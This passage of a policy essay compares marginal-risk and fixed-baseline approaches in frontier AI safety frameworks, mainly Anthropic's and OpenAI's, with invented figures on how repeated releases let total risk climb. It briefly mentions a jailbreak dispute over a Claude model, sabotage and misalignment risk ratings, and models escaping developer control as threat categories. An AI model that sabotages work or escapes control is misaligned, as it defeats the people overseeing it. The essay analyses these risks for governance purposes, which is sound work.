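 Anthropic keeps the structure of version 3.0 in it and separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy covers four dangerous abilities or uses:

| Capability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
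|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its current protections or improve them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
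| Working with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating research, for now AI research in particular | Pursue security research, log AI development, test alignment and publish reviewed reports | Make a strong argument covering states, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

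In the first row, the two columns nearly match, and Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously. The gap is widest in the last row, which covers automated research. There, the company recommends security that would probably have to withstand very capable attackers, but it promises only research projects and other measures that may help it reach that level. It says it can't guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

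Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now begins with less demanding safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do too or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower the protections it already had.

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on competitors:

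- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are well protected.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection. It will delay as needed until it can.
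- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could introduce a significantly better safeguard at a similar or lower cost than the competitor, it will make a significant effort to match its performance. It does not promise to delay.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, or is expected to, for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

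Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead follows from the collective-action argument. If no competitor is close, nobody can quickly take the company's place, so a delay has fewer drawbacks and gives more protection. But the appendix contains no promise to delay when a competitor has an equally capable model and weak safeguards, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. The company would then have to follow its own plan and meet its reporting duties. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it considered this appropriate.

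Karnofsky sees these promises mainly as signals of intent, since a company often can't tell how capable or well protected its competitors' unreleased models are. He would rather avoid a rigid promise that might commit Anthropic to a costly delay nobody thought useful.

The policy also contains a fixed baseline. A model reaches the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. In a footnote, Anthropic explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release in 2026 therefore can't keep an Anthropic model below this threshold, although Anthropic may still consider the competitor when deciding what to do next.

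### Reporting both the total and the difference

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, it has to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk already posed by other developers' models.

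Anthropic must meet additional requirements if it concludes that the absolute risk from the industry's AI systems is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

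These rules deal with a problem in the old competitor clause. Williams and Freund point out that a company that wants to use such a clause has an incentive to understate the added risk. Anthropic still has that incentive, but it must now also state the total risk, and people outside the company can ask why it is proceeding.

Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If a competitor would have agreed to slow down, or a government could have required it to, the risk from that competitor's models was avoidable, and Anthropic should not subtract it from its own. Anthropic must report its efforts to encourage regulation, which gives readers some evidence of whether a risk was avoidable.

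METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, where Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR found significant problems in the analysis and did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The conclusion could still be correct, but a published estimate of total risk is useful to readers only to the extent that the reasoning behind it is sound.

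The most recent report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, covers the period up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, approves of the company considering both the absolute risk and the risk it adds given that other developers exist. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). If a company published only the difference between its own models' risk and its competitors', readers could miss such a rise whenever the competitors' risk rose too.

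The August report also revealed that a protection Anthropic promises regardless of what others do had failed. For eleven months, until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web considers this more serious than the change in the misalignment rating. The disclosure supports the case for detailed reporting, but the failure is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a company is as careful as it intends to be.

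### Help that other models already give

Defenders of comparison also argue that similar models should be treated alike. If a dozen public models can explain how to exploit a particular software flaw, blocking a thirteenth for giving the same explanation does little to stop attackers. It hurts one company and its customers, and may send users to models with weaker protections.

In June 2026 Anthropic used this argument in a dispute with the US government over Claude Fable 5. It said that a jailbreak of the model gave no more help than other public models did, but the government restricted access. That summer an export control stopped two of Anthropic's newest models, according to a Politico report relayed by the Bulgarian news site Actualno in *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души* (2026). The decision followed a series of phone calls between officials and company executives, and some people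 in the technology industry worried that officials could restrict their products on a whim.

Anthropic had a reasonable point about that jailbreak if its comparison was accurate. Officials who wanted to stop people getting this help would have had to act against the other models too. But a jailbreak can be evidence about a model's protections in general. If it also works on untested requests in areas where the model is more capable than its competitors, the jailbreak could be harmful even if the other models give the same help on the tested requests.

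Consistency also doesn't settle whether to allow a new model, because officials can treat equal models equally by allowing all of them or restricting all of them. Fairness supports allowing the newest one only if restricting the others is impossible or undesirable. For open-weight models it may well be impossible, since nobody can recall the copies. But a government can order companies to change or withdraw models that run on their own servers.

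A rule based on comparison can also be unfair. Like Meta's threshold, it can be stricter for the first company to develop a dangerous ability than for later ones. Anthropic would treat itself and its competitors equally if it asked for the same safeguards on every model with that ability, no matter which company released one first. Its recommendations for the industry take roughly this form.

Anthropic drafted a confidential bill, obtained by Politico, that would limit when the government could act against a model. According to *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души*, the government could take strict measures only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developers' control. The Commerce Department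 could ask a federal judge to stop the model, and other agencies could not stop it themselves. This would give companies some protection against sudden decisions by officials. The reported test is based on the amount of harm, with no mention of what competitors' models can do.

### Whether others' recklessness is an excuse

Some critics reject the whole approach on moral grounds. They give the example of a laboratory that does dangerous research on viruses with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The existence of another equally careless laboratory would not make this work acceptable. "Everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but hardly when the whole population is at risk.

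A defender of marginal risk can agree about the laboratory. If accidents at the two sites are independent, the chance of a pandemic in a given month is 1% with one laboratory and 1.99% with both. The second adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as it would alone. Subtracting the baseline therefore removes almost none of the second laboratory's risk, because closing either laboratory would prevent nearly all the accidents it would otherwise cause.

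Subtracting the risk from models already released makes a large difference only when the same harm would happen anyway, for instance because an attacker who can't use one chatbot will use another. Misuse sometimes works like this. An AI system that escapes its developer's control is more like a laboratory accident, and another company's equally dangerous system does not make it harmless. A company that judges both kinds of danger by marginal risk needs to show in each case why the harm would happen without its model. Whether a model comparable to those already released adds little risk is partly a factual question.

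The moral objection still has force when the harm would happen anyway. Suppose a customer tells a shopkeeper that he wants poison to kill his wife, and the shop next door would also sell it to him. Most people would blame the shopkeeper for selling it, even though refusing would not have saved her. They think it is wrong to take part in some acts, even if taking part makes no difference to the outcome. Someone who cares only about outcomes may reply that refusing would have achieved nothing.

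The example is easier to judge than most release decisions, because the shopkeeper knows what the customer intends. An AI company serves millions of people and doesn't know which few want to do harm. Refusing to release a model also keeps it from everyone else. These differences make a release easier to defend, but they would count just as much if the company had no competitors.

A more ambitious reply is that people join a frontier company because they expect to improve the odds of a good outcome, not because they think one more reckless company would hardly matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that these choices matter enormously when many companies can build it. This claim needs different evidence from a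 claim of low marginal risk. A company would have to show that its research, example and influence prevent more harm than its models and its part in the competition cause.

The critics add that the right response to a shared danger is to agree that nobody will create it, and that a rule excusing each company because of the others makes such an agreement harder. Karnofsky accepts part of this. He would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause or slowdown looked like a real alternative, and he agrees that society can't leave the matter to companies. But he objects to promising a pause before anyone knows whether it would help.

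Williams and Freund think the collective-action problem is real, but argue that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should push for regulation harder than it had by early 2026. They also regret that the company dropped its promise to pause. They think an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have led others to act. They expect much less reaction to a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends going ahead. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without publishing the new reports.

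On balance, they still came to see the change more favourably than at first. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old competitor clause already gave it a way to avoid pausing. They thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to retain a promise it would not keep.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz jokingly sums up the defence of a dangerous model that adds little risk as "you should see the other guy". He writes more seriously in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still not be good enough. Comparing a company with its competitors can show that it is the best available, but not whether it is good enough.

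The same article describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin complained, among other things, that Anthropic had ended its unilateral promise to slow down or stop if it could not give sufficient assurance about the risk. Amodei answered by listing things the company had done at its own expense, such as filtering biology requests very aggressively, delaying its model Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly. They are evidence that Anthropic means what it says about safety, but they also show that a company can sometimes hold back when its competitors don't.

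## The case that repeated comparison lets total risk climb

The arguments for judging a release by the risk it adds are about a single decision, but developers make that decision repeatedly. With a moving baseline, each release raises the level of risk against which they judge the next. Critics argue that total risk can then grow a great deal without any release breaking the rule.

Their argument has four steps:

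1. A rule lets a developer release a model if it adds no more than a small amount to the risk at the baseline.
2. After the release, the baseline includes the new model and the risk it added.
3. The rule lets the next model add the same small amount on top of the higher baseline.
4. Nothing in the rule limits how often this can happen, so nothing in it limits the total.

Suppose R₀ is the total risk at the start, Rₙ is the total after n releases, and c is the most that one release may add. The rule then guarantees only that

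*Rₙ ≤ R₀ + n × c*

The right-hand side grows with every release. With a fixed baseline, the developer would compare every model with R₀ and keep the whole rise below some limit L:

*Rₙ ≤ R₀ + L*

The number of releases does not appear in this second formula, so making more of them does not raise the limit.

Groups with different interests have made this argument. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga warn that each model may look safe enough compared with existing ones while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to follow any stricter rules, calls the problem "risk creep". Williams and colleagues call it a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each company reasonably judges its own contribution to be small and nobody notices the total. They expect a gradual rise to provoke less immediate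 public backlash than a sudden one. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, make the same point about successive open releases in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

These warnings are about what the rules allow, not about the record of actual releases. How fast total risk could rise depends on the size and number of the steps and on how well developers can measure them, as a few invented figures illustrate.

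### A tenth more each time

Suppose AI models now have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a rule lets each release raise that chance by a tenth.

| Release | Annual risk afterwards | Added by this release |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100% | – |
| 1st | 0.110% | 0.010 points |
| 10th | 0.259% | 0.024 points |
| 20th | 0.673% | 0.061 points |
| 24th | 0.985% | 0.090 points |
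| 25th | 1.083% | 0.098 points |

Total risk exceeds 1% at the 25th release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the median gap between record-setting models at about seven weeks. At that pace, 25 releases take about 3.4 years. The 25th adds almost as much risk as all AI models posed at the start, and the developer approves it because they compare it with the 24 before it.

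Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to an exponential rise in risk. The rise is exponential only if each release may add a share of the current risk, as it may here. If each release could instead add a fixed 0.01 percentage points, the total would reach 1% at the 90th release, after about 12 years. Stating increases in absolute terms, as Koessler and colleagues advise, would therefore slow the climb considerably but not stop it.

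A rule that allowed no increase in risk would avoid the problem, at least if developers could measure risk perfectly. Williams and colleagues mention such a principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Applied to AI, it would block almost any more capable model whose safeguards had not improved as fast as its abilities. Developers' frameworks are more permissive, counting only increases that meet undefined standards such as "meaningful" or "material."

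### One large step or four small ones

If a rule barred any release that added more than 0.05 percentage points to the annual risk, a developer couldn't release a model that would add 0.2 points. But it could release four versions over the next few months, each adding 0.05 points to the risk from the one before. All four would pass, and the fourth would be the model that the rule had blocked.

Total risk can climb even if the developer is not trying to evade the rule. Companies release intermediate versions for ordinary commercial reasons, and they may do so more often as training gets faster. As releases become more frequent, a limit on the size of each step restrains companies less.

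Releasing models in small steps does give people time to react. After the first version comes out, the developer can watch for misuse and cancel the other three if it finds any. This is an advantage over releasing everything at once, but it depends on someone watching between releases and being willing to stop, and a comparison with the previous version does not ensure either. The advantage is also smaller for open-weight models, because the earlier versions stay available.

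A developer could instead limit the increase in risk per year. With an allowance of 0.05 points a year, a rise of 0.2 points would take four years however many versions the developer released, so it would gain nothing by splitting one upgrade into several smaller releases. Total risk would still have no ceiling, but it would rise at a known speed, which would give governments and defenders time to prepare.

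Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend that developers repeat the affected tests whenever they make a material change to a model's training data, later training, architecture, use of tools or form of release. This would help with a large change that a company presents as a minor update, but not with a series of changes that are each too small to be material.

### Ten developers at once

A limit on each developer also does not account for the number of developers. If one developer adds 1% to the existing risk every month, the total rises by about 13% in a year. If ten developers each do this, the total rises by about 10% in a month and more than triples in a year.

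Each of the ten companies would see only its own 1% in its records. If an eleventh company entered the market with its own allowance, total risk would rise a tenth faster, even though nobody had loosened any rule. Williams and colleagues consider this kind of gradual build-up plausible, especially if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

Total risk rises by the full 10% a month only if the ten models' contributions are separate. If all ten help the same few attackers with the same tasks, it rises by less, and how much less depends on the kind of harm.

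The developers could share a single allowance, but someone would have to divide it. If all ten split 1% a month equally, each would get 0.1%, and a newcomer could get a share only if the others gave up part of theirs. Settling the split would take an agreement between companies or a decision by a regulator, because no company can do it in its own safety framework.

### Increases too small for the tests to find

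A developer that wants to allow no increase at all can still miss one. Suppose it tests four successive models on a dangerous task, with 100 trials each, and finds success rates of 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. It then checks whether each difference could be due to chance.

The usual method is to divide the difference by its standard error, which measures how much such differences vary by chance. For two models with success rates p₁ and p₂, an average rate of p, and 100 trials each, the result is

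*z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p) / 100)*

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in twenty.

| Models compared | Difference | z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second (10% and 15%) | 5 points | 1.1 | No |
| Second and third (15% and 20%) | 5 points | 0.9 | No |
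| Third and fourth (20% and 25%) | 5 points | 0.8 | No |
| First and fourth (10% and 25%) | 15 points | 2.8 | Yes |

The developer can truthfully report three times in a row that it found no significant increase, even though the success rate rose from 10% to 25%. If it had compared each model with the first, it would have found a significant increase at the third model, with z just under 2.0.

"No significant increase" means only that the developer could not rule out chance. In the comparison of the first two models, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 14. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 15%, the developer would need about 700 trials per model. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100. A company can run that many automated tests, but that many trials with human volunteers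 would be expensive.

The Berkeley researchers describe two ways to deal with such uncertainty. A developer can check whether its best estimate of a model's uplift is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. With a threshold of 10 points, the second model passes on its best estimate, which is 5, but fails on the upper end of its interval, which is 14. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the researchers advise collecting a larger sample.

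The stricter method makes the developer responsible for showing that each increase is small, but the increases can still add up because the baseline moves with each release. A large enough sample would solve the problem of noise. The developer could then establish that each model adds 5 points and no more than 10, and so release all of them.

The Berkeley researchers also tell developers to look for "substantial" increases in risk, which they define as greater than detectable, so fewer increases count as substantial when the test is weak. But they recommend comparing models with standard tools such as internet search. If risk keeps rising with each model, the total increase over that kind of baseline will eventually be large enough to detect, while the increase over the latest release may never be.

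### Why the baseline rarely falls

Small increases in risk would matter less if decreases were just as common. Open-weight models are one reason to expect fewer decreases, because they stay in the baseline permanently. The Berkeley researchers therefore object most strongly to comparing an open-weight release with the developer's previous one, which they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

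An open-weight model can become more dangerous after its release. Concordia AI and Z.AI describe how a professional team could remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, which people with no special skills could then download and run. The altered copy becomes part of what is available. The original developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it.

Companies can remove closed models from the baseline by retiring them, but this makes little difference if they do so mainly to make room for more capable ones. Withdrawing an old model doesn't lower the baseline if its replacement gives an attacker more help.

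The baseline also depends heavily on the least careful developer. Suppose attackers succeed 2% of the time with each of four companies' well-protected models and 12% of the time with a fifth company's model. A post-AI baseline is the risk from the riskiest model available, which here is 12%. It stays at 12% even if the four careful companies improve their safeguards until attackers succeed only 1% of the time. But it rises to 15% as soon as a sixth company releases a model with which attackers succeed 15% of the time.

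Williams and colleagues write that the approach lets "the least responsible actor" set the standard for the industry. They describe a "race to the bottom" in which one company abandons a safety norm and others lower their safeguards to keep up. This could happen quickly, unlike the slow boiling-frog dynamic. It could also start with a company that has no safety framework, because other companies would still judge their new models against the one it released.

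Anthropic tried to prevent this in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, by leaving other advanced AI systems out of the baseline. The company could later reduce the protection on a model if society's defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but not merely because competitors' models were dangerous too. The competitor clause Anthropic added in October 2024 weakened that principle.

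The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information for others to check. If every developer kept that promise, standards could not fall. But if one company stayed outside the agreement and released a poorly protected model, the baseline would drop, and the others could lower their own standards without breaking the promise. The promise would be stronger if it were tied to the standards in place on a particular date.

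### What the argument assumes

The invented figures depend on the assumptions that risks add up, defences stay the same, and nobody checks the total. Defenders of comparison can dispute all three.

They can say that risks do not simply add up, because an attacker who uses one model would often have used another. This is a good objection to adding together the risks of ten models as if each existed alone. It has less force against a series of releases by one developer if the developer measures the change in total risk each time. The overlap is then already gone from each figure, and the changes must add up to the whole rise:

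*(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀*

If a release adds no risk, its term is zero. A well-protected model that draws users away from careless competitors could have a negative term. Developers might never use their full allowance, so the total might never reach 1% in the example with steps of a tenth. The critics have shown that the rule would not prevent such a rise, but not that the rise will happen.

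Defences do improve. Software companies fix flaws, and DNA manufacturers can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Concordia AI and Z.AI account for this in their framework, where a model crosses a risk threshold when its capabilities, the people who could misuse it and the settings in which they could do so together exceed what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous this year could therefore be acceptable later. Open-weight models may help by giving defenders tools they can run and adapt themselves.

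If each release raises the risk by a tenth, defences must cut it by about 9% between releases to keep the total level. At one release every seven weeks, that means roughly halving the risk every year. If defences cut it by only 5%, the total still passes 1%, but not until the 53rd release, after about seven years. Better defences can therefore delay the rise considerably, even when they improve too slowly to prevent it.

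Concordia AI and Z.AI accept that the outcome depends on whether defences outpace attackers, but they also scale precautions to how a model compares with the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them calls for the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter measures. As closed models improve, an open model with today's frontier capabilities will eventually need only the lighter measures, even if society is no better prepared for it. The two organisations partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release.

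Anthropic already reports the absolute risk from its own models, and OpenAI's competitor clause has a condition on overall risk. But Ziosi and colleagues find that developers tend to judge each risk separately in their frameworks, often without stating how to combine them. Financial losses from cyberattacks are hard to add to deaths from a biological weapon or violations of people's rights. A company that managed to do so would still have a total only for its own models. Publishing a total would also only record the rise in risk unless someone had to act when the total reached a certain level.

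Some defenders would answer that total risk is too hard to measure and that differences are the best anyone can do. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, starts from a similar difficulty. An organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system often can't establish how well either one performs, because the results come late, cost too much to collect or can never be known. The researchers therefore propose a way to assess the difference in risk without that information.

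In their situation, the new system replaces the old one and is meant to improve on it without adding risk. A new frontier model usually joins the others on the market, and developers' rules let it add some risk. A method that is sensible for replacing a system is therefore less reassuring when each new system joins the earlier ones.

A developer can tell that total risk is rising without knowing how high it is, by adding up the differences it measures at each release. In the example with 100 trials per model, none of the three 5-point increases is significant, but they add up to 15 points, and the developer already has the data to see that this total is significant. If it runs a separate experiment for each pair of models, the errors also build up, so it would do better to occasionally test the newest model directly against the oldest.

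### What a fixed baseline would catch

A developer could use the same allowances but apply them to the whole rise since the start. The results would be quite different.

| Situation | Compared with the latest release | Compared with a fixed starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Each release raises the risk by a tenth | All 25 pass | The second fails, at 21% above the start |
| A rise of 0.2 points comes in four parts | All four pass | The second fails, at 0.1 points above the start |
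| Ten developers each add 1% a month | All pass | Depends on whether they count one another's models |
| Success rises from 10% to 25%, with 100 trials per model | No significant increase | Significant from the third model onwards |

An allowance that seems reasonable for one release may be much too strict for all of them together. In the first row, the developer would have to stop at its second model, with an annual risk of about 0.12%. It might reasonably choose a higher limit, such as 1%, which would allow only the first 24 models. To choose that limit, it would have to decide how much total risk is acceptable, which it can put off indefinitely if it considers only the next release.

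A fixed baseline is not enough if ten developers each count only the risk they add themselves. Suppose each may raise the risk by up to a tenth above the starting level, and each raises it by 1% a month. None would reach its limit until the tenth month, but by the end of the ninth the total risk would already be about 2.4 times its starting level. To catch the rise sooner, the developers would have to compare the starting point with a world that contains everyone's models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses as its baseline a world in which nobody uses language models. That baseline could work here if it were compared with a world containing every model in use, not just the one under assessment.

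A fixed baseline helps with noisy tests because the real difference keeps growing while the random error stays about the same size. But any error in measuring the baseline carries over into every later comparison. If the first model's true success rate was 5% and the developer recorded 10%, every later model's increase over the baseline would look 5 percentage points too small. So a developer that plans to use one baseline for years should measure it with far more than 100 trials.

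## The case for a fixed limit on risk

If AI raises the chance of an engineered pandemic to 1% a year, people are in the same danger whether one release caused the rise or 25 did. Supporters of a fixed limit therefore want someone to set the acceptable level of risk before the next model exists, and then to hold that model to it whatever competitors have released in the meantime.

A fixed limit can take three forms. It can cap the probability of a particular harm. It can name abilities or outcomes that a developer must prevent or place under special safeguards. Or it can cap the increase in risk over a fixed baseline. These forms require different evidence, and each leaves a different gap.

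### A cap on the probability of harm

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung define a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. Their definition of risk combines likelihood and severity, so a threshold has to state both. For instance, a developer might accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people.

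Koessler and colleagues cite an example of fixed limits from nuclear safety. In 2020, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation treated a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Industries that use two thresholds like this typically require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A plant with a risk of 1 in 5,000 would exceed the upper limit even if an older plant were riskier.

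Setting the limit in advance matters because companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. Expressing the limit in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company compare its spending on biological and cyber dangers. The limit doesn't dictate which safeguards to use, so developers can switch to cheaper ones that still keep the risk below it. However, a company that can no longer adjust the limit still has an incentive to adjust its risk estimate, and can do so.

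A numerical limit also means little unless it specifies which hazards and what period it covers. US regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the old total of 90. A developer that applied the limit of 100 to each hazard separately would allow about three times as much risk. A limit covering twelve months would fit a company's business cycle, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, and the limit would not cover harm that occurred in the third year.

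Where AI worsens a danger that already exists, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase in risk rather than the total, and to state that limit in percentage points rather than as a percentage of the existing risk. If the baseline is fixed, such a limit works like a cap on the total, set at the baseline risk plus the permitted increase, but if the baseline moves, each new model may add the same amount again. Koessler and colleagues leave open which baseline to use, but they warn against counting the systems that companies expect competitors to release, since each company may then behave recklessly partly because it assumes that the others will.

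Anthropic once had a limit of this kind, though without a number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The company stopped making this commitment unilaterally in February 2026. Although "acceptable" was open to interpretation, the commitment applied to the level of risk rather than the latest change in it.

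For now, Koessler and colleagues would let probability limits inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They would use these limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. A developer would choose a limit on the probability of a given harm, map the ways a model could cause it, and work out which abilities would push the estimated risk over the limit without safeguards. The developer would then base day-to-day decisions on tests for those abilities.

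### Naming what must not happen

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, or other factors such as safeguards and the setting in which the model is used.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at Berkeley, was written partly to help companies and governments set fixed limits on risk. The researchers count severe harm to public safety, human rights and the economy as intolerable, along with worsening inequality and unwelcome changes to a society's values. The dangers they list include weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They want thresholds that prevent these outcomes, and would rather accept "good, not perfect" thresholds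 than wait for better data.

They also recommend a margin of safety. As an invented example, suppose a model would become dangerous once it could complete 50% of the tasks in a test. Suppose also that the test may understate the model's ability by 10 points, and that users may gain another 10 by finding better prompts after release. The developer should then act when the model scores 30%, because a model that scores 50% may already be able to complete 70% of the tasks.

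The breadth of the list makes some of its limits hard to apply. A laboratory can test whether a model designs a pathogen, but it is much harder to say at which release discrimination becomes intolerable, because the harm comes from thousands of separate uses of many models. The Berkeley researchers include such harms because they think a narrow focus on weapons lets companies overlook damage that current models already do. For harm that builds up across many models, a limit on the total makes more sense than a limit for each model.

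OpenAI's Critical thresholds are the clearest example of limits on named abilities. The April 2025 text describes them as follows, slightly condensed:

| Area | A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious US category; or, connected to equipment, complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
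| Cybersecurity | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention; or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Do the work of a superhuman research scientist; or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months running |

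None of these descriptions depends on what other companies' models can do. If ten competitors' models can already break into well-defended systems, an eleventh that can do so is still Critical.

In all three areas, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It could specify safeguards without putting them in place, but the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A model that crosses the Critical threshold can therefore still reach the public if OpenAI judges the protections good enough.

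OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the protections, which it now judged sufficient. Two days later it released Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In November it gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, another model it rated Critical, which was built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

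The threshold did change what OpenAI did, but "halt further development" in 2025 did not mean a ceiling on capability. OpenAI had expected to update the framework again before any model reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite was under way, but two weeks later the company still assessed Astra by the 2025 cybersecurity wording.

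### Freezing the baseline

A developer can compare each new model with a baseline that doesn't change. OpenAI does this for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High threshold, one level below Critical, if it helps novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) create known threats meaningfully more than unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021" would. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the baseline includes no modern chatbots, and later releases can't be added to it.

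OpenAI uses a later baseline, 2024, for self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in this category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Researchers already had AI tools that year, so the baseline includes some AI, but it is still fixed. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the tools its researchers used last month, an assistant that improved a little every month might never reach the threshold.

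For new chemical and biological weapons, the corresponding baseline in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. For automated research, Anthropic asks whether AI progress has become twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as it has ever been without such help over at least three generations of models. Even if AI-assisted progress became normal, the company could not use that faster pace as the starting point for the next doubling.

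In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if progress stayed level only because AI tools were offsetting a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A company with a firmly fixed baseline may therefore still have to decide whether to compare current progress with past progress or with what current progress would be without AI, since the two comparisons can give different answers.

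Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, shows most clearly why a company might want a fixed baseline. Anthropic measured the increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse against the risk at the time from sources such as search engines and textbooks. In a footnote, it excluded other advanced AI systems from this baseline but allowed for later changes in society's defences and in the availability of dangerous information.

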